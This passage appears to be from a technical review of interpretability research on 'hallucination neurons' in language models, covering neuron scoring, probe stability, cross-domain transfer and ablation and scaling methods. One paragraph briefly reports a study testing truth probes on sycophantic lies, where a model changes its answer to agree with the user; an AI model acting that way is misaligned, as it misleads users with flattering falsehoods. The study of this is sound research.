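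A third score compares how often a neuron is active in the two groups. A neuron that is active on 30% of hallucinated answers and 10% of faithful ones would score 0.2. Extreme values can't distort this score, but it ignores how strongly the neuron is active. It also needs a cutoff for what counts as active, because the smooth functions in current gated layers rarely output exactly zero.

Vankadaru and colleagues rank neurons by their individual AUROC, which depends only on the order of the values. They use the larger of each neuron's AUROC and one minus its AUROC, so that neurons that are less active on hallucinations also count. Replacing CETT with a simpler measure, the output of the gate alone, made little difference for detection in their models, and the resulting probes almost always scored within 0.003 of each other.

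### Active neurons and influential ones

None of these scores measures how a neuron affects the answer. A neuron with a high CETT may raise the scores of "Paris" and "Mars" equally, which leaves the choice between them unchanged. Later layers may also cancel its output.

Gradient attribution is an attempt to measure influence. Researchers choose an outcome $s$, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and calculate how fast it changes as the neuron's activation $z_j$ changes:

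$$a_j = z_j \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}$$

A neuron with an activation of 5 and a slope of 0.01 gets an attribution of 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.2 and a slope of 2 gets 0.4. Integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons and truth neurons, averages the slopes between zero and the actual activation because the slope at one point can be misleading. Attribution is still an estimate, and it depends on the outcome chosen, so researchers should check it by intervening on the neurons.

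Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) did so for general language modelling in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They worked with rows of a model's weight matrices and also call these rows neurons. Zeroing a row of the gate or up-projection matrix silences one neuron in the usual sense, but zeroing a row of the down-projection or attention matrices, which they also included, does not. LLaMA-3.1-8B has nearly 1.4 million rows across all these matrices.

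The researchers ranked the rows of five models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, by seven methods. These included random order, the average size of a row's weights, its average activation, and two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. Relevance propagation works backwards from an output, dividing the credit for it among the parts of each layer in turn. The methods that needed data used 128 short Wikipedia passages. The researchers then zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, without retraining, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so a good method should keep perplexity low.

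| Model | Random | Weight size | Average activation | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 548,000 | 364,000 | 93,800 | 288 | 603 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 102,000 | 48,300 | 89,800 | 599 | 993 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 762,000 | 1,050,000 | 140,000 | 830 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,190,000 | 7,380,000 | 65,900 | 724 | 229 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.16 billion | 317,000 | 188 million | 514 | 135 |

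Attribution did better than activation in every model, usually by a factor of a hundred or more. Averaging the two attribution rankings did better still in four of the five models, reaching 66 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The activation ranking was very repeatable, with a correlation of 0.994 between the rankings from 8 and from 128 passages in that model, so a method can give almost the same list every time and still be wrong about which rows matter.

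Attribution worked less well than it appears from the table. Removing 30% of the rows damaged the models under every method. With the averaged ranking, LLaMA-3.1-8B's mean accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 67% to 39%, while the weaker methods left it at about 30%. Much of the advantage also came from choosing the right layers. When the researchers took the same number of rows from each layer as integrated gradients had, but picked the rows at random, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity was 1,301, much worse than 98 but far better than 762,000. The same control for relevance propagation gave 459, better than the 830 from the method's own choice of rows.

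Attribution was less consistent at finding the most important rows. Zeroing the top 30% according to relevance propagation did slightly less damage to LLaMA-3.2-3B than zeroing a random 30%. The audit also did not include CETT, which, unlike a plain average of activations, adjusts for differences in scale between layers. The audit is good evidence against treating activity as a measure of influence, but it does not directly test how Gao and colleagues select their neurons.

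### NeuroActiSep

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, combine several of the safeguards against confounding with a score based on the difference of means. They select neurons using CounterFact, a collection of facts sorted by relation, such as a person's place of birth. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they build 4,000 pairs, each with one truthful and one hallucinated answer. Both answers in a pair concern the same relation but different facts, so the type of question can't separate the groups, although differences in how well known the subjects are still might.

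They measure activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This rules out the answer's wording and length as explanations, but not familiarity or confidence, since the model has already read the question.

For each neuron, the method takes the activation $z$ and subtracts the gate's raw output $u$, before the function σ is applied. It then compares the averages of this quantity in the two groups and multiplies by the length of the neuron's output vector:

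$$R_j = \left|\,\overline{(z_j-u_j)}_{\text{hallucinated}} - \overline{(z_j-u_j)}_{\text{truthful}}\,\right| \; \lVert w_j \rVert$$

The researchers chose this version because it detected hallucinations best overall of the three they tried, but it can give a high score to a neuron that contributes very little. Suppose the up-projection's output is 1 and the gate's raw output is −4 on hallucinated answers and −2 on truthful ones. With the usual choice of σ, the activations are about −0.07 and −0.24, a difference of 0.17. Subtracting the gate's raw output from each activation increases the difference to 2.17, about thirteen times as large.

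To make the list less dependent on one sample, they divide the data into three folds, keeping all wordings of a fact in the same fold. They leave out each fold in turn, score the neurons on the other two, and let each round nominate its top neurons. The final list ranks neurons by how many rounds nominated them, with the average score breaking ties. It has as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 4,096 for the Mistral model. The researchers then keep this list fixed and train new probes on it for other datasets. The AUROCs below are for linear probes, except in the two rows for confidence measures:

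| | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| CounterFact: random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| TriviaQA: selected neurons | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
| TriviaQA: final-layer residual stream | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| TriviaQA: asking the model if its answer is true | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.720 |
| TriviaQA: lowest-scoring token in the answer | 0.625 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
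| TruthfulQA: selected neurons | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.744 |

The selected neurons generalized to new questions and outperformed the final-layer residual stream on TriviaQA. In Qwen and Llama, though, they at most roughly matched the best simple confidence measure. A small neural network trained on the same neurons did clearly better, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. A similar network trained on the residual stream reached 0.82 to 0.84.

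On CounterFact, an equal number of random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. The neurons with the highest scores probably repeat much of one another's information, while a random set of several thousand is more varied. Selection was more useful for very short lists. On TriviaQA, lists of 4 to 256 selected neurons always beat the average of random sets from the same layers, and the advantage was largest for the shortest lists. On TruthfulQA, the advantage disappeared above 64 neurons in Mistral and above 128 in Llama, and there was none in Qwen. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not silence or amplify any neurons, so their results apply only to detection.

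## Would another sample, method or subject pick the same neurons?

A list of neurons is good evidence of where hallucination happens only if it is reproducible. If a new sample of questions, a slightly different method or another subject gives different neurons that predict errors equally well, the list depends more on how the neurons were selected than on the model.

### Detection in six models

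Gao and colleagues tested their probes on new questions from four sources: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real web searches), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and questions about invented things. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each. Each cell below gives the accuracy (%) of a probe on the H-Neurons, followed by the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
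|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

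The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Their average lead was 16 points on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and 12 to 13 points on NQ-Open and BioASQ. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where the probe did worse than guessing. The paper nevertheless describes the advantage as consistent across all models and settings. The small size of Llama's list, only about nine neurons, can't fully explain the exception, because Mistral-Small's list is even shorter as a share of the model and reached 86.6%.

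Comparing selected neurons with random ones is a fair test of whether the selected neurons can detect faithfulness, but a weak test of whether faithfulness is localised in them. A handful of neurons drawn at random from several hundred thousand will mostly be poor predictors, so a selected list can easily outperform them even if thousands of other lists would do just as well.

Vankadaru and colleagues found signs in their four models that other neurons can work about as well. Their selected neurons clearly beat random ones from the same layer only when the probe used fewer than about 50, and the difference disappeared by about 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons from one layer gave an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.863 for the best selected set. Their L1 probe for this model kept 3,046 neurons at its best layer, whereas Gao and colleagues kept about nine in the whole model. The two studies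 used different questions, different amounts of data and probably different penalties, so the counts don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to treat "fewer than one in a thousand" as a fact about Llama.

### The same neurons before instruction tuning

A chatbot begins as a base model trained only to predict text, and instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests. Gao and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on the tuned models, unchanged, to the base models. AUROC was above chance (0.5) for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

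They also measured how much tuning had changed each neuron's weights, and ranked the neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). Randomly chosen neurons would average 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, but for the Gemma and Llama models they report only "above 0.58".

The experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the claim that H-Neurons already predicted errors before tuning, which is narrower than their conclusion that these neurons originate in pre-training. It doesn't show that the neurons made the base model hallucinate. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would pass the same test, since a base model also makes more mistakes about obscure subjects. Gao and colleagues also compared the H-Neurons with guessing rather than with random neurons, which had already beaten guessing in the tuned models. A probe trained from scratch on the base model might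 have chosen other neurons.

Tuning can also change how a model represents truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version. These probes read the residual stream, so the result doesn't contradict the stability of the H-Neurons' weights. It suggests that the weights of a few neurons can stay stable while the model changes considerably elsewhere.

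### Why an L1 penalty keeps one of two similar neurons

An L1 probe generally keeps no more neurons than it has training examples. With 4,000 examples, the list for Gemma 3 4B could include at most about 1% of the model's neurons. The penalty tends to keep only one of several similar neurons, so the list also depends on which examples are in the sample.

Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.95. In one sample of questions, A's correlation with the hallucination label is 0.42 and B's is 0.40. In the simplest case, linear regression on standardised values, a neuron gets a nonzero weight only if its remaining association with the label, after subtracting what the other neurons explain, exceeds λ. If λ is 0.1, A gets a weight of 0.42 − 0.1 = 0.32. B's remaining association is 0.40 − 0.95 × 0.32 = 0.096, which is just below λ, so its weight is zero.

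In another sample, the correlations with the label might be 0.40 for A and 0.42 for B. The probe would then give B a weight of 0.32 and A a weight of zero. The two lists would have no neuron in common, although the two probes would make nearly the same predictions.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) explains that in linear regression, the L1 solution is unique with probability one if the predictors come from a continuous distribution. Researchers who rerun the same fit on the same data should therefore get the same list of neurons, which can make the list look more robust than it is.

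Adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.5 in the first sample would give A and B weights of about 0.14 and 0.11, so both would stay on the list. Breheny points out in the course notes *High dimensional data analysis* that this combined penalty always has a single solution, even when L1 alone allows several.

### Resampling the data and changing the method

To measure how much two lists agree, researchers usually use Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

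$$J(S_1, S_2) = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two lists of ten that share six neurons contain 14 distinct neurons in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or 0.43, even though they share more than half their neurons.

Cavus and colleagues used it in their re-test of H-Neurons. They studied Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and ran three checks on the neuron lists for Gemma. First, they looked for neurons outside each list whose activity had a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 with that of a neuron on it. Second, they repeated the selection on five resamples of the training data. Third, they fitted a probe with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top neurons as the L1 probe had kept.

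| Training questions | Neurons on the list | With a close correlate outside it | Jaccard between resamples | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate. If the resampled lists were of equal length, a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 would mean that two lists of ten typically shared six or seven neurons. The selection was therefore far from random, but too unstable to support the claim that these particular neurons are special.

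The individual checks have weaknesses. Neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so some of the correlates may be poor substitutes. The L2 comparison is strict, since a neuron ranked 50th out of 348,160 would count as a miss. Cavus and colleagues describe their cutoffs as rules of thumb. Even so, we would expect all three results if L1 were picking representatives from groups of similar neurons, and it's hard to think of another explanation that fits them all as well.

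The lists also changed with the questions. Those for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four is still far more than chance would produce, because two random lists of these lengths would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. Gemma's list for TriviaQA and MedGemma's list for BioASQ shared three neurons, even though both the model and the questions differed.

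One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also on Gemma's lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues propose it for further study without claiming that it encodes hallucination. Recurring more often than chance is weak evidence that it does, because a neuron that tracks unfamiliar names or low confidence would also tend to recur.

Changing how activity is measured can replace almost the entire list of selected neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons of one layer by CETT and by the output of the gate alone, which gave nearly identical detection results. The two top-50 lists shared between one and four neurons, depending on the model. The top-500 lists shared roughly 45 to 70.

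Vankadaru and colleagues also compared the top 50 neurons at two token positions around the start of the answer, and found at most about three in common. Overall activity patterns across the top 500 neurons were very similar at the two positions, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a measure that reaches 1 for identical patterns. They infer that the same hallucination signal appears in different neurons at different positions. They may be right, but the measure compares all of the activity, most of which may have nothing to do with hallucination, so any two large groups of neurons that process the same questions might score highly.

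To make their selection more stable, Chen and colleagues fitted a probe with both penalties to 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that it picked more than 60% of the time. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed. This is a good way to remove accidental choices, but it can also omit a real signal. If two neurons were perfect substitutes and the probe picked each of them half the time, both would miss the cutoff. The added L2 penalty makes this less likely.

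### Moving a probe to another subject

Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every probe on every subject. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models, with training subjects in rows and test subjects in columns.

| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
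| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The probes transferred badly, averaging 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the probes' discriminative power, but that percentage is measured from zero. Guessing gives 0.5, so the advantage over guessing fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. The drop appeared in all five models.

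Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different populations of hallucination neurons. This goes well beyond their data, partly because they didn't report how many neurons the lists for different subjects had in common. When they compared lists for the same subject across random seeds, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.467, which means about a third of the neurons changed from one run to the next. (If the seed had affected only the fitting, the lists should have been nearly identical, so it probably also changed the training examples, or else the fitting stopped early.) Different lists for law and finance would mean little unless they differed more than lists for the same subject do.

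Their definition of hallucination is also very broad, because it includes every wrong answer. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task is to judge whether an action is acceptable, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. A model that calls a neutral sentence positive has misread it rather than invented a fact. For half of the subjects, it would be more accurate to say that the probes predict task errors.

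The answer formats differ too. The general questions ask for free text, the legal ones have five options, the scientific ones have four, the financial ones have three classes, and the moral and code ones have two. When there are only two possible answers, a probe can predict errors just by detecting which answer the model gave. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and is wrong in 50% of its "yes" answers but only 10% of its "no" answers. A probe that detects only the word "yes" would have an AUROC of about 0.74. On another dataset where the two error rates were reversed, the same probe would score 0.26.

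That could explain the scores well below 0.5, which Vaddi and Vaddi take as evidence that neurons linked to errors in one subject are linked to correct answers in another. The lowest score was 0.210, for a probe trained on code and tested on moral questions in Nemotron-4B. The same test gave 0.651 in Llama and 0.662 in Qwen. These differences would make sense if each model overuses a different answer. Wording alone can also reverse a probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero on negated versions of those statements, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every comparison. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

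Some of the extreme scores may also be noise. The moral test for Llama had only 26 answers. If half of them were wrong, a useless probe would often score as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7.

Legal and scientific questions were the main exception to the poor transfer, with averages of 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured reasoning, but their shared format seems at least as plausible an explanation, since they are the only two multiple-choice tests with four or more options. A shared format didn't help transfer between the moral and code tasks, but there was little signal to transfer, since even the code probe reached only 0.585 on code.

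We can partly separate format from subject using the results of Vankadaru and colleagues, whose four datasets are all medical. Two contain multiple-choice exam questions, and two contain questions about research abstracts. We averaged their published scores over the four models and got 0.61 for probes moved between the exam sets, 0.72 for probes moved between the research sets, and 0.55 for probes moved from one kind of question to the other. That last average is about as poor as the transfer between law, finance and the other subjects. Chen and colleagues found something similar within single academic references, where a probe for errors in one field, such as the title, was close to useless for another, such as the author names.

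Ying and colleagues kept the format similar and changed the subject, using true and false claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind of claim worked well on the others. This isn't a direct replication of the H-Neurons test, because the labels recorded whether a claim was true, not whether the model had made a mistake. But the result counts against the idea that changing the subject is enough to make a probe fail.

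### A shared signal without a shared list

Cavus and colleagues compared three sets of short factual questions, so the task hardly changed. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B, again with the training set in the rows:

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

Every probe did better than guessing on every set. The TriviaQA probe did better on BioASQ than on new TriviaQA questions, which suggests that errors on BioASQ are unusually easy to detect. The BioASQ probe was the best on its own questions and the worst elsewhere, so it may have relied partly on features peculiar to that dataset. Because this re-test counted refusals as wrong answers, a probe that detects refusals could transfer well without detecting false statements.

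A probe can have an above-chance AUROC on new questions and still classify the answers no better than guessing. The BioASQ probe ranked wrong answers somewhat higher than right ones on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but its cutoff was badly placed for both. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, where guessing would score 0.5. A user would have to reset the cutoff with labelled examples from the new source.

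The results for BioASQ and NQ-Open are the most informative about localisation. Their lists had no neuron in common, yet the NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ. Ying and colleagues used a measure of similarity between probes that helps to explain how this is possible. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity they read, the similarity is

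$$\frac{\theta_1^\top \Sigma\, \theta_2}{\sqrt{\theta_1^\top \Sigma\, \theta_1}\;\sqrt{\theta_2^\top \Sigma\, \theta_2}}$$

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the earlier example, one probe used only neuron A and the other only neuron B. The Jaccard similarity of their lists and the ordinary cosine similarity of their weights are both 0, but this measure gives 0.95, the correlation between the two neurons. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

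Probes can largely agree despite low overlap, which weakens some apparent evidence for separate mechanisms. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that, in five models, the directions separating right from wrong answers on three benchmarks had pairwise cosine similarities no higher than 0.31. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues fitted L1 probes to the residual stream for seven datasets, and most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their dimensions.

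Azizian and colleagues also tested transfer directly and found that it often failed. Probes for general factual questions worked on one another's datasets, as in Gemma, but those for mathematics and BioASQ did not transfer well. The BioASQ result conflicts with the 0.868 in Gemma. The studies used different models, probed different parts of them, and judged answers differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

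The two groups also disagree about what a probe trained on many tasks can show. Ying and colleagues trained one on all their kinds of statement, including sycophantic lies, and it worked on every kind. They take this as evidence of a general truth direction that the narrower probes had missed. Azizian and colleagues found that a jointly trained probe did nearly as well as the specialised ones, but no better than a probe made by adding up their weights. The joint probe could therefore be several unrelated detectors combined into one. Training on many tasks and testing on one left out would be more convincing. When Azizian and colleagues did that, performance dropped substantially on every dataset.

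The evidence suggests that, at least for short factual questions, many neurons share a signal and each list includes only some of them. If researchers silence the neurons on one list, closely correlated neurons stay active, so a small effect on the model's answers wouldn't show that the signal is unimportant.

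## What exactly do ablation and scaling change inside the model?

Researchers can silence a neuron in several ways, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron. Each method replaces the neuron's activation $z_{j,t}$ with some other value $v$ while the model runs. Because the layer's output is a sum over neurons, the immediate effect is simple:

$$h_t' = h_t + (v - z_{j,t})\,w_j$$

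Ablating or scaling a neuron changes how much of one fixed vector its layer adds to the residual stream. The other neurons in that layer are unaffected, but later layers receive a slightly different residual stream, so their activations change too.

The replacement has to happen before the down-projection. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code for silencing attention heads in GPT-2 small that zeroed part of the output after the heads had been mixed together. Its results had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. The same mistake is possible with neurons, because zeroing entry $j$ of $h_t$ removes a little of every neuron's output instead of the output of neuron $j$.

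### Six ways to replace an activation

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1.0 at the token of interest, averages 0.8 over a dataset and rarely falls below 0.5.

| Operation | Replacement value | In the example | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $v = 0$ | 0 | $-1.0\,w_j$ |
| Mean ablation | $v = \bar z_j$, the average over a dataset | 0.8 | $-0.2\,w_j$ |
| Resampling | $v = z_j(x')$, the value on a random other input | 0.7 | $-0.3\,w_j$ |
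| Optimal ablation | $v = a^*$, the constant that disturbs the model least | 0.75 | $-0.25\,w_j$ |
| Patching | $v = z_j(x_{\text{pair}})$, the value on a matched prompt | 0.5 | $-0.5\,w_j$ |
| Scaling by α = 2 | $v = \alpha z_{j,t}$ | 2.0 | $+1.0\,w_j$ |

Zero ablation changes the output five times as much as mean ablation here. Mean ablation removes only the neuron's deviation from its average, while zero ablation also removes the $0.8\,w_j$ that the neuron adds to a typical token, which later layers have received throughout training. If zero ablation breaks the model, the cause may be the loss of that constant, even if the variation in the neuron's activation carries no useful information.

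For a neuron that averages close to zero, the two methods are nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them on tests of grammar. In five model families whose average activations were near zero, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

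Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, but it can also mislead later layers by giving them a value that suggests a different input or contradicts the rest of the residual stream. They call the second effect spoofing. To minimise it, they search for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{z_j = a}(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

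where $M(x)$ is the normal model's output, $M_{z_j=a}(x)$ is its output with the activation fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. They tested whole attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of mean ablation and 17.7% of resampling. Most of the measured "importance" under the usual methods was therefore spoofing. Single neurons may differ. Optimal ablation is also a demanding test for hallucination neurons, since the constant is chosen to preserve the model's normal outputs, including its wrong answers.

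Resampling can do more damage than zero or mean ablation, even though it uses values the neuron really takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% with zeros and 50% with means, but to between 18% and 27% with values from unrelated text. No method did the least damage in every model they tried. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found zero ablation more stable than mean ablation. It therefore makes sense to try more than one method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by repeating its main zero-ablation tests with means.

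Patching is a narrower test than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which researchers run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite some activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the test picks out components that deal with the particular landmark. If the researchers replaced the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the test would pick out components that deal with language.

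The choice of pair matters just as much for faithfulness. If we paired a document that puts the Olympics on Mars with an otherwise identical one that puts them in Paris, patching would find neurons that carry the location. It would miss a neuron that makes the model follow documents in general, because that neuron would be equally active in both runs. To find it, we would need to vary the instruction, for example by telling the model to follow the document in one prompt and ignore it in the other.

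### Scaling is linear for one neuron

Gao and colleagues multiply the activation of every H-Neuron by the same factor α, between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 is the same as zero ablation. They argue that scaling changes a neuron's CETT in proportion to α. If the neuron's own output is $h^{(j)}_t = z_{j,t}\,w_j$, scaling makes it α times as long and adds $(\alpha - 1)\,h^{(j)}_t$ to the layer's output, so

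$$\text{CETT}_{j,t}(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert h^{(j)}_t \rVert}{\lVert h_t + (\alpha-1)\,h^{(j)}_t \rVert} \approx \alpha\,\text{CETT}_{j,t}$$

The approximation works because one neuron normally contributes very little to its layer's output. Take a neuron with a CETT of 0.02 in a layer whose output has length 10. The neuron's own output has length 0.2, which becomes 0.6 when α is 3. The layer's output then has a length between 9.6 and 10.4, depending on the direction of the neuron's output. The new CETT is therefore between 0.058 and 0.063, close to the predicted 0.06.

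Gao and colleagues conclude that α has a linear relationship with the neuron's "functional importance". Their derivation shows only that the relative size of the neuron's output grows linearly with α. The effect on the model's behaviour depends on the later layers, which are not linear.

The derivation also covers only one neuron, but the experiments scale a whole set. If $S$ is the combined output of the selected neurons in a layer, scaling changes the layer's output to $h_t + (\alpha - 1)\,S$, and $S$ may not be small. Suppose the set contains 100 neurons with a CETT of 0.01 each. If their outputs all point in the same direction as the layer's output, they add up to the entire layer output (100 × 0.01 = 1). If they are at right angles to one another, their combined length is a tenth of the layer output's length (√100 × 0.01 = 0.1). If they come in opposite pairs, they cancel out.

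When α is 3, scaling the aligned set triples the layer's output. Each neuron's own output also triples, so its CETT stays at 0.01 instead of rising to 0.03. In the right-angled case, each CETT rises to about 0.029 if the rest of the layer's output is also at right angles to the set, so the approximation is still good.

This probably matters little for the shortest lists. Gemma 3 4B has about 35 H-Neurons in 34 layers, about one per layer, and Mistral-7B has about five in total. It matters much more for a list like the one Vankadaru and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, with 3,046 neurons in a single layer. When a list spans several layers, even a short one, scaling a neuron in an early layer also changes the input to selected neurons in later layers, so their activations may already have risen or fallen before they are scaled.

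Like zero ablation, scaling also changes the part of a neuron's output that is the same for right and wrong answers. If a neuron's activation is 0.7 on right answers and 0.9 on wrong ones, doubling it increases the difference from 0.2 to 0.4, but also adds about $0.8\,w_j$ in both cases. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) avoids most of this shared change for attention heads by scaling only the difference between a head's normal output and its output with the relevant connections blocked.

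A shared factor also scales every neuron by the same amount. *CANS* (2026) gives each neuron its own factor, weighing the benefit for the intended behaviour against the harm to the model's other abilities. It applies these factors to the columns of the down-projection matrix, which has exactly the same effect as scaling the activations and adds no computation when the model runs.

### States the model never met in training

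When α is large, later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. If the amplified neurons add a vector as long as the residual stream itself and at right angles to it, everything else in the stream shrinks by about 30% after rescaling. In later layers, the amplification can also open gates that are almost always closed.

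Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network in which changing the activations produces a misleading result. They shifted the activations of one class of inputs by the average difference between the two classes, which should make the network assign those inputs to the other class. It did, but for one of the two inputs the shift worked only by activating a unit that no natural input of either class activated. A researcher who looked only at the output would have taken the result as confirmation of how the network normally tells the classes apart.

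Patching carries the same risk, although it uses real values. Suppose the activations of two neurons always stay within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but taking the first number from one run and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Leaving the circle is harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states and repeating the test in different contexts.

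*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how to measure an intervention's effect on activations. It compares the direction and length of the altered activations in Gemma 3 with natural variation over 3,000 trials, using similar interventions at the next token position as a control. The activations moved about equally far from their normal state at both positions, but the effects on the model's stated confidence were very different, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the change in confidence.

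### What a dose-response curve adds

A single ablation gives two measurements, one with the neuron and one without it. Scaling the neuron by several values of α can show whether behaviour changes gradually, whether amplification and suppression have opposite effects, and where the model starts to break down. Gao and colleagues found that some curves rose and then fell, and suggest that strong amplification pushed the model outside its normal states. Fitting a single slope to such a curve would hide the reversal. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports single slopes only after checking that a straight line explains at least 90% of the variation.

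The same α can be a mild dose for one neuron and an extreme one for another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure doses against a matched pair of prompts, one true statement and one false. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's two activations and Δ is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the current one, then setting it to $v$ is a dose of

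$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

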